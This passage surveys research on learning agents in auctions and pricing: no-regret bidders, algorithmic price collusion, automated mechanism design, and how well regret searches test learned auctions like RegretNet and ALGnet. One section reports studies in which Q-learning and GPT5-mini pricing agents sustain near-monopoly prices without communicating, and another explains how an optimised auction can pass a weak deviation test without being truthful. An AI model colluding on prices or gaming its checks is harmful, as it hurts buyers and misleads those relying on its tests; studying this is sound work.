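Both agents still behave as no-regret learners. Any fixed bid would have earned the low agent at most a negligible amount per auction, because the rival almost always bids above 0.5. If the low agent's bids were spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, the average price would be 0.25. The simulated price is a little higher because the low agent won a few early auctions, which raised the weights of its higher bids.

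Suppose a user with a true value of 0.4 faces a rival who truthfully declares 0.5. If she declares 0.4, she almost always loses and earns practically nothing. If she declares 1, her agent becomes the high agent and wins almost every auction at an average price of 0.27, so she earns about 0.13 per auction. In a single second-price auction against a truthful rival, a bid of 1 would have made her pay 0.5 for an item worth 0.4 to her. Her misreport also gives the item to the user who values it less, and the seller receives 0.27 instead of the 0.4 that truthful bidding would bring.

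An even higher declaration would earn her more. Her agent would make fewer low bids early on, which would leave the rival's weights closer to even and the price closer to 0.25. If the rival's declaration is fixed below a limit somewhat less than twice the winner's true value, the winner's best declaration is therefore the highest that the software accepts. The loser is indifferent between all declarations that lose. The meta-game thus has many equilibria, and Kolumbus and Nisan see no natural way to choose among them. They cannot predict the seller's revenue either, because it can be close to half of whatever the loser declares.

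Kolumbus and Nisan also found low average prices with two other algorithms. The price was 0.270 with Hedge, which updates weights exponentially, and 0.26 with follow the perturbed leader, which picks the bid with the best record after adding random noise to the records. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, extend the result to deterministic truthful auctions in general, showing that the runner-up may never converge to truthful bidding, however long the agents play. The ratio of the agents' learning rates can also determine whether they converge. With learning bidders, some randomised auctions guarantee more revenue than a second-price auction with a minimum price, probably because the losing agent occasionally wins by chance and so keeps learning.

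Training history also matters. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that a broad class of learners converges to truthful bids in second-price auctions after an initial exploration phase in which all the agents bid at random. During this phase, an agent that would otherwise lose every time has many chances to learn that bidding higher is profitable. Kolumbus and Nisan also expect smaller revenue losses in real advertising auctions, where there may be many bidders and values change from one auction to the next, but they say it is far from clear that the losses would be small.

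### Which equilibrium do the learners reach?

The record of play among no-regret learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but the learners need not reach a Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of bids in which no bidder would gain by switching to one fixed bid for every round. The bids can be correlated, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each bidder randomises independently.

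Kolumbus and Nisan give an example for a first-price auction between two bidders who both value the item at 1. In every round both make the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal probability, and a coin toss decides who wins. Each bidder earns half of 1 minus the average bid, or about 0.271. A bidder who considers a fixed bid can expect at most:

| Fixed bid | Share of rounds won | Average payoff |
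|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Just above 0.46 | 50% | 0.27 |
| Just above 0.64 | 75% | 0.27 |
| Just above 0.73 | 100% | 0.27 |

None of these beats 0.271, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The seller receives about 0.46 on average. In a Nash equilibrium of the same auction, the two bidders would bid the price up to about 1.

We can therefore infer little about revenue from the fact that agents have no regret, and the algorithm determines which outcome they reach. For any coarse correlated equilibrium, there is a pair of no-regret algorithms that reaches it. Each follows a fixed schedule of bids until the other departs from its own schedule, then switches to an ordinary learning algorithm.

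Multiplicative weights and many other common algorithms are mean-based: they rarely choose a bid whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. Two such learners could not sustain the pattern above. When the rival bids 0, a bid of 0.01 wins outright, while a bid of 0 wins only half the time. Both bids lose to the rival's other three bids. The total payoff from bidding 0.01 would therefore pull ahead, and the learner would drop the bid of 0.

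Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the play of two mean-based learners converges in a first-price auction, the high agent almost always wins and pays about the low agent's value. Unlike in the second-price auction, the price can't stay low. The winner pays its own bid, so if the low agent's bids fall, the high agent has a reason to lower its bids too, and the low agent can then win at a profit by bidding more. With values of 1 and 0.5, the simulated bids settled near 0.5.

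For the users, this is the outcome of a truthful second-price auction, in which the user who declares the higher value wins and pays the lower declared value. Vickrey's argument applies to the declarations, so a user can gain at most a vanishing amount by misreporting. The first-price auction, which is not truthful in a single round, becomes truthful for users of these agents, and the second-price auction stops being truthful. The proof assumes that the agents' average play converges, but Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that this assumption is unnecessary for multiplicative weights.

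The result does not carry over to a first-price auction for two advertising slots. In their example, the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one, and a click is worth 1 to each of two users. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, one user declares as high a value as possible and the other declares about 0.54. Together the users keep 89% of the total value. The seller gets the other 11%, compared with the 31% it gets when both users declare the truth. Each user would prefer to be the one who declares high, but if both declare high, both lose money. These figures come from a formula that closely matches the simulated bids, but Kolumbus and Nisan have not proved that the agents must bid this way.

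### Choosing the algorithm too

Users also choose which learning agent to deploy. In pricing, their choices may lead to algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) collects several objections to the evidence for such collusion. In the best-known experiment, by Calvano and colleagues, two Q-learning programs needed about 1.5 million rounds to start colluding, which would take more than 40 years at one price change every 15 minutes. The programs also had identical settings, which could amount to coordination in advance. And a seller might do better with a different algorithm, so no rational seller would then choose the one that colludes.

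Luo and colleagues test these objections by making the choice of algorithm a game. Two sellers set prices repeatedly, and each chooses a type of pretrained pricing policy and a rate at which it goes on learning. For Q-learning, they trained 500 pairs until their policies converged, then sorted the resulting policies into three groups:

- Less colluding policies achieve little collusion with their training partner.
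- Colluding policies earn high profits with that partner, but a rival who best-responds can exploit them.
- Robustly colluding policies earn high profits in both situations.

Each seller has ten options: three learning rates for each group and one randomly initialised strategy. Luo and colleagues matched policies from different training runs for 10,000 rounds, or about three months of price changes, and used the average profits to build an empirical game. They measured collusion on a scale from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for monopoly profits.

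When both sellers had unit costs of 1, in one equilibrium both chose colluding policies with the fastest learning rate, and collusion reached about 70%. Collusion reached about 50% in a mixed equilibrium that also included robustly colluding policies. Pairs that had trained together exceeded 80% with little or no further learning. These results suggest that joint training inflates collusion, consistent with the objection, but that collusion does not depend entirely on it.

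Other settings gave less collusion. The table uses average profits from the full version of *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) for the most common pair of strategies in each equilibrium. The table's figure for the first case is below 70%, presumably because the average includes early rounds, before the sellers had learned to collude. The profits are rounded, so the percentages are approximate.

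| Unit costs | Rounds | Most common choice in equilibrium | Profits | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10,000 | Colluding, fast learning | 0.28 each | 50% |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 10,000 | Less colluding, slow learning | 0.29 each | 30% |
| 1 and 1 | 3,000 | Robustly colluding, slow learning | 0.24 each | 17% |
| 1 and 0.8 | 10,000 | High cost: robustly colluding, slow; low cost: less colluding, slow | 0.19 and 0.36 | 27% |

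For costs of 0.8, the table shows the pure equilibrium, but a mixed one also exists. With unequal costs, the cheaper seller has more to gain from undercutting. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion then no longer persists, although both sellers still earn somewhat more than the competitive 0.17 and 0.31. Calvano and colleagues found 76% collusion with an even larger cost difference, but both of their sellers had to use the same settings.

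Luo and colleagues draw best-response graphs to show which strategies do well against which. Each arrow compares what a strategy earns against an opponent with the most that any available strategy earns against that opponent. Robustly colluding policies do best with slow learning, which preserves their robustness. Colluding policies do best with fast learning, because they can adapt before a rival exploits them for long. The objection about irrational choices is correct for the randomly initialised strategy. It reaches about 65% collusion against itself, but most pretrained strategies exploit it, so a rational seller would not choose it.

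The result also depends on the initial Q-values, which can be optimistic, as if the rival will collude, or pessimistic. When sellers could choose either, the equilibrium contained only robustly colluding policies with pessimistic values, and there was less collusion. The available learning rates matter as well. With five rates between 0.3 and 0.7, the colluding policies were no longer in the equilibrium, and the remaining robustly colluding policies sustained about 40% collusion.

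### Bandits and language models

The second family of algorithms uses upper confidence bounds (UCB), a method for bandit problems, where a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It adds a bonus to the average profit of prices it has rarely tried, then picks the price with the highest total. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, sellers limited to UCB strategies colluded more than those limited to Q-learning, and earned about 0.30 each in equilibrium. Luo and colleagues then added the randomly initialised Q-learner to the UCB strategies. Sellers chose it with 48% probability in equilibrium, although it had been a poor choice against other Q-learners. An equilibrium among UCB strategies is therefore weak evidence about what sellers would do with a wider choice of algorithms.

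For language models, a strategy consisted of a prompt and a history of earlier play. The main comparison used six strategies for OpenAI's GPT5-mini, with four price levels and 50 rounds. The equilibria contained only two of the six. One had a history of play against tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move, and an instruction to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it. The other had a history of play against a robustly colluding Q-learning policy and no strategic instruction. Against themselves and each other, the two strategies earned between 0.29 and 0.31. Luo and colleagues describe these payoffs as close to perfect collusion, but they are roughly 60% to 75% on the paper's own scale. With only 40 runs per pairing, the margins of error on regret are almost 0.01, so the ranking of the two strategies is uncertain.

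Without any history or strategic instruction, the same model earned 0.23 against itself, barely more than the competitive 0.22. The smaller GPT5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price. An earlier study by Fish and colleagues had found collusion with a similar prompt, but Luo and colleagues could not repeat it because the models were no longer available. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the collusion seems to have come from the histories. The strategy trained against tit-for-tat could restore high prices after a long price war by offering high prices repeatedly, though only against some rivals.

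Luo and colleagues conclude that rational sellers may end up colluding without communicating, and that how much they collude depends on what they expect of each other. This partly answers the objection about long training, since policies that have never played each other can collude within months. But those policies have already been trained on the same pricing game, with the same costs, and the study treats that training as free and unlimited. A seller who had to train a policy in a live market would lose money on the policy's early mistakes, and the meta-game leaves out that loss.

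## How do computers design mechanisms, and where do deviation tests enter?

A computer can choose a mechanism's rules as well as test them. In automated mechanism design, the designer states a goal, such as high revenue, and a program looks for the rules that best achieve it while giving participants no reason to deviate. The program therefore has to check for profitable deviations as it designs. One approach adds a constraint to the problem for every possible misreport. Others simulate strategic behaviour under each candidate mechanism, or train a neural network while an algorithm searches for misreports that exploit it.

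### A constraint for every misreport

In *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, Conitzer and Sandholm proposed having a computer design a new mechanism for each situation. The computer needs a list of the possible outcomes, each participant's possible types and their probabilities, and each type's payoff from each outcome. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem sometimes doesn't apply to a mechanism designed this way, because the theorem concerns voting rules that have to work for all preferences and the computed mechanism only has to work for those on the list.

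The program can consider only truthful mechanisms because of the revelation principle. Suppose a mechanism works well even though participants misreport their types. The designer can add software that asks each participant for their type and submits the report that this type would have made in equilibrium. The outcomes stay the same, and nobody gains by lying to the software, because a lie would only make it submit a report that the participant could have made in the original mechanism but had no reason to. There is no such guarantee with the learning agents that bid for advertisers, because a false declaration to one agent can change what rivals' agents learn.

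Conitzer and Sandholm give an example small enough to solve by hand. A mechanism has to choose one of three outcomes for two participants. Participant 2 gets 4 from outcome C and nothing from A or B. Participant 1 has two equally likely types:

| Participant 1's type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Payoff from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The goal is the highest total payoff. A designer who could see the types would choose C for the first type and A for the second, for an average total of 6. But the first type gets nothing from C and would earn 1 by claiming to be the second type. The best truthful mechanism that doesn't randomise chooses B for the first type, which lowers the average to 5.

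The mechanism can instead choose C with probability x and B with probability 1 − x when participant 1 reports the first type. Telling the truth then earns this type 2(1 − x) and lying still earns 1, so truthfulness requires 2(1 − x) ≥ 1, or x ≤ 1/2. The total payoff when participant 1 has this type is 2(1 − x) + 4x = 2 + 2x, which grows with x. The best choice is therefore x = 1/2, which raises the average to 5.5.

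Both the goal and the constraint are linear in x, which makes this a linear programme, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently. With more types, write x(k | i, j) for the probability of outcome k when participant 1 reports type i and participant 2 reports type j, and u₁(i, k) for what outcome k is worth to participant 1 with type i. If truth must be best whatever the other participant reports, the programme contains this constraint for every true type i, misreport l and rival report j:

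Σₖ x(k | i, j) u₁(i, k) ≥ Σₖ x(k | l, j) u₁(i, k)

The left side is the payoff from reporting truthfully, and the right side is the payoff from misreporting. Participant 2 has constraints of the same form. If truthful reporting only has to be best on average against a truthful rival, the programme averages both sides over the rival's types, so one constraint replaces the separate constraints for each rival type.

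Randomising also makes the computation easier. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that without it the problem is NP-complete even for two participants, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

### Counting the constraints

In an auction with two bidders and two items, suppose each bidder values each item at one of ten levels. A type is a pair of values, so each bidder has 100 types, and each type has 99 possible misreports. If truth must be best on average, there is one constraint per misreport, which gives 9,900 per bidder and 19,800 in all. If truth must be best against every report by the rival, each constraint splits into 100, for a total of 1.98 million. Conitzer and Sandholm study settings without payments. In an auction the programme also chooses payments, but this adds no incentive constraints.

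| Bidders | Items | Levels per item | Types per bidder | Constraints, truth best on average | Constraints, truth best against every report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 19,800 | 1.98 million |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 125 | 31,000 | 3.9 million |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 29,700 | 297 million |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.0 million | 2.0 billion |

Dütting and colleagues took 69 hours to run a linear programme of the size in the second row. With a finer grid, they had still not finished after more than a week.

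On the grid, the solution needs no further test because every misreport has its own constraint. But real values fall between grid points. When Dütting and colleagues drew values continuously between 0 and 1 and rounded them to the nearest grid point, bidders' average regret was 0.019. Some bidders also had to pay more than their items were worth to them, which inflated the revenue. Even an exhaustive check covers only the types and misreports that the designer listed. A finer grid covers more of them, but the problem soon becomes too large to solve.

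### Solving a game for each candidate

Many designers can change only part of a mechanism. A government is more likely to adjust a tax rate than to replace its tax system. Phelps, McBurney and Parsons, in *Evolutionary Mechanism Design*, add that an electronic exchange can rarely ask all traders for their valuations before it matches them. The revelation principle may not help in such cases, because the truthful equivalent of the best mechanism can lie outside the set the designer can choose from.

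*Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman, 2012) illustrates this with two people who disagree about which of two options to take. Each has a value between 0 and 1 for getting their way, and all values are equally likely. Both submit bids, and the higher bidder gets their way and pays the other h times the winning bid plus k times the losing bid. The designer sets h and k, each between 0 and 1.

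Truthful bidding is an equilibrium only when h = 1/3 and k = 0. The winner then gets 4/9 on average and the loser gets 2/9. Suppose instead that the winner pays the loser's bid, so that h = 0 and k = 1. In equilibrium, someone with value t now bids t/3 + 1/6, which is truthful only when t = 1/4. But the winner now averages 7/18 and the loser 5/18, so the gap falls from 2/9 to 1/9. A designer who wants a small gap and considers only truthful mechanisms of this form will miss the better one.

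Vorobeychik and colleagues find such mechanisms with a loop:

1. Pick a candidate, here a pair of values for h and k.
2. Find an equilibrium of the game it creates.
3. Score the outcome of that equilibrium and check any constraints, such as a minimum revenue.
4. Use the score to pick the next candidate, and repeat for a set number of steps.

They pick candidates with simulated annealing, a search that usually moves to better candidates but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck at the first local peak. The search started from random values, without the formulas for equilibrium bids, and arrived at h = 0 and k = 1 every time.

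The deviation test is part of steps 2 and 3, because a score means little if participants would abandon the strategies that produced it. The solver computes best responses repeatedly and may stop before the strategies have settled. Vorobeychik and colleagues therefore accept a candidate only if the last two rounds of strategies agree closely for nearly all types. Because there are infinitely many types, they check a random sample. By their formula, 298 samples without a failure give 95% confidence that failures affect at most 1% of type combinations, assuming all failure rates were considered equally likely beforehand.

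Their solver handles only two-player games with payoffs of a simple form. For more complicated mechanisms, the designer can use empirical mechanism design, which simulates a set of strategies under each candidate mechanism and solves the resulting empirical game. Wellman and colleagues trace its first explicit use to a 2006 study of the Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game. In the first tournament, the software traders had bought far too many supplies. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman asked whether the organisers could prevent this by charging more for storage. They built an empirical game for each of several storage costs, so that the traders' strategies could adjust to each one. Higher costs reduced buying, but no cost in the range they considered reasonable eliminated the excess.

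Trying settings one by one is impractical when the designer has several numbers to choose. In 2019, Areyan Viqueira, Cousins, Mohammad and Greenwald looked for the most profitable minimum prices in a set of simultaneous advertising auctions, with a separate price for each. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the revenues measured so far and uses it to choose which prices to try next, favouring those whose predicted revenue is high or still very uncertain. Each set of prices they tried still required its own empirical game, in which the bidders chose among plausible rules of thumb.

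### One model for a range of mechanisms

Building a separate game for each candidate mechanism limits how many a designer can compare; the storage-cost study covered five. In *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design*, Gatchel and Wellman (2026) train one neural network to predict payoffs across a range of mechanisms, so the designer can look for equilibria at settings that nobody has simulated.

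Their case is an auction in which five advertisers compete for four slots on a search page and the publisher sets a minimum bid (the reserve price). After a first round of bids, each advertiser sees its provisional slot and the current prices and may revise its bid. The revision arrives in time only with some probability, so the first bid matters. Advertisers choose among ten strategies.

One version of the network takes the reserve price and the rivals' mixed strategy, and predicts what a bidder would earn from each of the ten strategies, averaged over all types. The other also takes the bidder's own type (its value and a quality score for its advertisement), and the analyst averages the predictions over many randomly drawn types. With either version, the analyst uses the predictions to find candidate equilibria, then checks them in the simulator. A candidate passes if no bidder can gain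 more than 0.01 by switching to another of the ten strategies.

Gatchel and Wellman trained six networks of each kind on reserve prices up to 8 and tested them on prices up to 15. On average, the results were:

| Result | Network without the bidder's type | Network with the bidder's type |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that failed the check, reserve up to 8 | 1.58% | 1.52% |
| Candidates that failed the check, reserve above 8 | 43.71% | 1.85% |
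| Reserve prices above 8 with no confirmed equilibrium, out of 140 | 69 | 2 |

This is probably because only bidders whose value multiplied by quality reaches the reserve price can win a slot. A network that receives the bidder's type can learn this relation and apply it to higher prices. The advantage depended on having enough data. When the training prices stopped at 4 or 5, the two versions did about equally well outside that range.

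The best reserve prices for the publisher lay between about 6 and 8. The networks without types left so many gaps that revenue could have had a second peak near 11. The networks with types ruled this out, and the simulator confirmed the equilibria behind this conclusion.

Gatchel and Wellman then used the second kind of network to look for a deviation outside the original ten strategies. They divided bidders into five equal-sized groups by value multiplied by quality, and let a bidder use whichever of the ten strategies did best for its group. In the simulator, this new strategy gained more than 0.01 against the equilibria at the best reserve prices, even though those equilibria had passed the test against the original ten. With the new strategy available, bidders might settle on different behaviour, and the publisher would have to work out the best reserve price again.

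### Training an auction against a search for misreports

RegretNet, a system by Dütting and colleagues, calculates revenue as if everyone bid truthfully and trains the auction until truthful bidding leaves almost no regret. This avoids solving a game for each candidate auction. RegretNet's two neural networks both receive all the bids.

For each item, the allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder receives it and the probability that nobody does. Its last layer is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the auction never allocates the same item twice.

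The payment network produces a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder. If zᵢⱼ is bidder i's probability of getting item j and bᵢⱼ is her bid for it, she pays

payment of i = fraction of i × Σⱼ zᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ

For example, suppose a bidder bids 0.8 and 0.5 for two items and gets them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. Her expected value according to her bids is 0.92, so with a fraction of 0.6 she pays 0.552. The formula ensures that a truthful bidder never pays more than the value she expects to receive, but the training has to make truthful bidding her best strategy.

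The measure of success is expected ex-post regret, which takes the best misreport for each combination of values and averages the gains. Write rgtᵢ(w) for bidder i's regret, where w stands for all the weights of the two networks. The designer wants the highest revenue for which every rgtᵢ is zero. Dütting and colleagues turn this into a single quantity to minimise, called the augmented Lagrangian:

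C(w) = −revenue(w) + Σᵢ λᵢ rgtᵢ(w) + (ρ/2) Σᵢ rgtᵢ(w)²

Each λᵢ is the weight that C gives to bidder i's regret. Suppose that a small change to the auction would raise revenue by 0.02 and bidder i's regret by 0.01. If λᵢ is 1, the change lowers C by about 0.01, and training moves towards it. If λᵢ is 5, the same change raises C by about 0.03. The program regularly increases λᵢ by ρ × rgtᵢ, so the weight keeps rising as long as the program measures any regret for that bidder. Training therefore mostly raises revenue at first and mostly removes regret later.

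To measure regret, the program needs the best misreport for every bidder and every combination of values. It looks for one by gradient ascent. A neural network's output changes smoothly with its input, so the program can calculate which small change in a bid would raise the bidder's payoff fastest, make that change, and repeat. In the experiments, one training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 combinations of bidders' values.
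2. For each bidder in each combination, start from a trial misreport and move it uphill 25 times.
3. Subtract the payoff from the truth from the payoff at the final misreport, and average the differences to estimate each bidder's regret.
4. Keep the misreports as they are and adjust the weights of both networks slightly, in the direction that lowers C.
5. Store the misreports as starting points for the next time the same batch comes up. After every hundredth batch, also update the λᵢ.

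Step 4 changes the auction, so yesterday's best misreport may no longer be the best one, and the search has to follow.

For one bidder and two items with values between 0 and 1, where theorists know the best truthful auction, RegretNet earned 0.554, compared with an optimum of 0.550. It could exceed the optimum only because it was not perfectly truthful, although its measured regret was below 0.001. For two bidders and two items, where the optimum is unknown, it earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction from two families that are truthful by construction. In the setting where the linear programme took 69 hours, RegretNet took about nine hours, and its measured regret was below 0.001, compared with 0.019 for the linear programme. RegretNet also handled five bidders and ten items, a problem far too large for a programme that lists every type. All these regrets come from a search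 by gradient ascent, so they may be too low.

### An auctioneer and a misreporter

RegretNet's results depend heavily on how fast λ and ρ rise. Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game*, trained it for five bidders and ten items with the schedule that Dütting and colleagues had used for one bidder and two items. Revenue fell from 6.749 to 4.768, though regret fell too. Because the weight on regret changes during training, a designer can't use C to judge whether an auction with revenue 1.01 and regret 0.02 is better than one with revenue 1 and regret 0.01.

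A theorem attributed to Nisan suggests an answer. Any auction for a single bidder with average revenue P and average regret R can be turned into a truthful one with revenue (√P − √R)². The idea is to let the bidder pick any outcome that the old auction could have given her, at a discount:

- Reduce every payment by a fraction δ and let the bidder choose what she likes best. The new auction is truthful, because she already gets her favourite option.
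- The discount is worth more on expensive options. If she switches to an option that was cheaper by d, she gives up a discount of δd. In the old auction, no switch gained her more than her regret r, so she will switch only if δd ≤ r.
- Her choice therefore lowers the original payment by at most r/δ, and average revenue is at least (1 − δ)(P − R/δ). Setting δ = √(R/P) gives (√P − √R)².

By this standard, the auction with revenue 1 and regret 0.01 is worth 0.81, and the one with revenue 1.01 and regret 0.02 is worth 0.75. Even a small regret can therefore greatly reduce an auction's value. Whether the theorem extends to strategyproof auctions with several bidders is an open problem, but Rahme and colleagues also use its formula as a training goal for auctions with several bidders.

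Their system, ALGnet, trains two players against each other. The auctioneer is a pair of networks for allocation and payment, much like RegretNet's. The misreporter is another network, which takes the bidders' true values and returns a misreport for each bidder. It replaces the separate gradient ascent for every combination of values. Since similar values usually call for similar misreports, what it learns from one combination helps with the next. The misreporter's training maximises the bidders' total payoff from misreporting in the current auction. The auctioneer's training minimises

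−(√P − √R) + R

where P is total revenue from truthful bids and R is the bidders' total regret, estimated from the current misreports. The last term gives low regret slightly more weight, which Rahme and colleagues found to speed up training.

In each round, the program updates the misreporter several times and the auctioneer once. Early in training, it also occasionally resets the misreporter to random weights. Rahme and colleagues report that these resets are not necessary but make training faster.

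ALGnet did about as well as RegretNet. With five bidders and ten items, it earned 6.781 with an average regret of 0.0039 per bidder, while RegretNet earned 6.778 with regret below 0.005. The difference in revenue is much smaller than the variation between ALGnet's own training runs. ALGnet is easier to use because the auctioneer's goal stays the same throughout training, so nobody has to tune a schedule for each new auction. It could also keep adapting while the range of bidders' values slowly doubled, whereas a RegretNet trained on the original values could not.

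### Designing against a fixed tester

A deviation test that misses some deviations can do much more harm when a program uses it to choose among thousands of candidate mechanisms than when it is used to check one finished mechanism. The program keeps the candidates that score well, and a candidate can score well either because its regret is low or because the test misses the profitable deviations.

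Suppose a program must choose between first-price and second-price rules for the two-bidder auction, and scores each rule by its revenue from truthful bids minus twice the bidders' total regret. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and both bidders are truthful, the winner pays 2/3 on average in the first-price auction and 1/3 in the second-price auction. Total regret is 1/3 in the first and zero in the second. The correct scores are therefore 0 and 1/3, so the program should choose the second-price auction.

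If the tester instead tries only bids above the true value, it finds no gain in either auction. The program then picks the first-price auction, which scores 2/3 against 1/3 for the other. But the tester has misjudged that auction, because actual bidders would bid half their values. The auction would raise 1/3 on average, half of what the program forecast.

The testers in use can also miss profitable misreports. Gradient ascent stops at a local maximum, even if a very different misreport would earn more. RegretNet resumes each search where it left off, so up to 80 passes through the data can add up to 2,000 steps, but they all continue from one starting point. If a change to the auction moves a profitable misreport out of the search's reach, C falls just as it would if the misreport had stopped being profitable. Moving the misreport may even be easier than making it unprofitable, because the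 auction can then keep the revenue it would lose by becoming truthful.

ALGnet's misreporter, by contrast, learns as the auction changes. But it is a single network of limited size, and it outputs only one misreport per bidder for each combination of values. The auctioneer's loss omits any gains that this network misses.

Empirical mechanism design tests each mechanism against a set of strategies. If a reserve price looks profitable only because the set lacks the strategy that would defeat it, a search for the highest revenue will tend to select that price. Using their ten strategies, Gatchel and Wellman built a deviation that refuted the equilibria at the best reserve prices, but they didn't measure how much revenue the publisher would lose as a result.

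One precaution is to test the finished mechanism with a search that played no part in its design. Dütting and colleagues partly do this. They use gradient ascent again in their final evaluation, but start it from 1,000 random misreports for each bidder and combination of values and report the largest regret found. This can reveal profitable misreports that the training search missed. The precaution is weaker if the designer keeps adjusting the auction until it passes, because the evaluation then becomes part of the design process, and the auction may pass because the evaluation misses profitable misreports too.

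## How accurate is the regret reported for learned auctions?

The regret that designers report for a learned auction is only as accurate as their search for misreports. Dütting and colleagues start their final search from 1,000 random misreports for each bidder, but the designers of some later systems searched much less thoroughly. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems with stronger searches. RegretNet's reported regret was mostly accurate. In one setting, the stronger searches found three times as much regret for ALGnet as its own search had, and about 70 times as much for RegretFormer, a newer system.

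### Starts, steps and step size

The tester takes a trained auction, draws several thousand combinations of bidders' values, and does the following for each bidder in each combination:

1. Draw a number of random misreports, each with a bid for every item.
2. Improve each one by gradient ascent. At every step, b becomes b + γ × (slope of the bidder's payoff at b), where b is the list of bids and γ is the step size.
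3. Keep the misreport with the highest final payoff and subtract the payoff from bidding truthfully.

The average over bidders and combinations is the reported regret.

The number of starts matters because the payoff can have many peaks, and each start climbs only one of them. If one random start in 100 leads to the highest peak, a search with 100 starts will miss it 37% of the time. A search with 1,000 starts will almost never miss it.

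The number of steps and the step size together limit how far a misreport can move. Suppose a bidder would gain 0.03 by lowering one bid by 0.3, and the slope is 0.1 throughout. With a step size of 0.001, each step moves the bid by 0.0001, so 300 steps cover a tenth of the distance and find a gain of 0.003. With a step size of 0.1, the search covers the full distance in 30 steps. But where the slope is 10, a step size of 0.1 moves the bid by 1. If values lie between 0 and 1, this step spans the whole range and jumps over any peak in between. Many programs use Adam, a version of gradient ascent that adjusts each step to recent slopes, but it can also fall short or overshoot.

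You and colleagues list very different settings for the four systems:

| System | Random starts | Steps from each | Step size | Total steps per bidder and combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 2,000,000 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 | 20,000 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) presents RegretFormer, which processes bids with attention layers. The designer sets a regret budget, the largest acceptable total regret as a share of revenue, and training adjusts the weight on regret to stay within it. CITransNet also uses attention and takes extra information about the bidders and items as input.

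### Swapping the settings

You and colleagues tested three of the systems on auctions with three bidders and ten items, using each system's own search settings and those of the other two. Each bidder's value for each item is uniform between 0 and 1. The regrets are in thousandths, as in all the tables below:

| Search settings | Regret found in RegretNet | Regret found in ALGnet | Regret found in RegretFormer |
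|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet's | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer's | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

None of the settings works best for every auction. On ALGnet, one start with 1,000 large steps found more than twice as much regret as ALGnet's own settings, which use 300 starts with 300 small steps. On RegretFormer, ALGnet's settings found almost 14 times as much regret as RegretNet's, even though RegretNet's use more starts and more steps. The smaller step size is the likely reason, because RegretFormer's payoffs probably have steep, narrow peaks that large steps jump over. But ALGnet's settings miss three quarters of RegretNet's regret, presumably because 300 small steps don't go far enough.

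Because every search gives a lower bound on regret, a tester can safely try several settings and report the highest result.

You and colleagues then varied the starts and steps for ALGnet, apparently keeping its own step size:

| Random starts | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.14 | 1.56 | 3.89 | 4.63 | 4.67 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 1.86 | 4.11 | 4.67 | 4.69 |
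| 1,000 | 0.17 | 2.59 | 4.46 | 4.77 | 4.78 |

With ALGnet's original settings of 300 starts and 300 steps, the measured regret is only a third of what the same starts give after 2,000 steps. Increasing the steps from 300 to 1,000 tripled the measured regret, while increasing the starts from 300 to 1,000 raised it by two thirds. By 2,000 steps, the measured regret had levelled off at about 0.0047.

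Ivanov and colleagues had also found higher regret estimates with a longer search. They trained RegretNet with a tight regret budget in a setting with three bidders and ten items. The 50-step search used in training estimated regret at 0.9 times the budget, while a 1,000-step search on new data estimated it at 3.7 times the budget.

Testing a learned auction thoroughly can take much longer than designing it. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, a search with 300 starts and 100 steps took three hours and found a regret of 0.00015. A search with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps took 216.9 hours and found a regret of 0.00524. Dütting and colleagues trained RegretNet for an auction of this size in less than 13 hours.

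### A lower bound from single items

A much quicker calculation can show that a search has failed. It considers only misreports that change the bid for one item and leave the others truthful. For bidder i and item j, the gain from the best such misreport is

regretᵢⱼ = max over bᵢⱼ of uᵢ(bᵢⱼ, true values for the other items) − uᵢ(true values for all items)

where uᵢ is bidder i's payoff with the rivals' bids fixed. A bidder who may change all her bids may also change just one, so her full regret is at least as large as the best of these gains:

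regretᵢ ≥ max over j of regretᵢⱼ

Suppose a bidder can gain 0.02 by misreporting her value for the first of two items, or 0.01 by misreporting her value for the second. Her regret is then at least 0.02, whatever she could gain by misreporting both.

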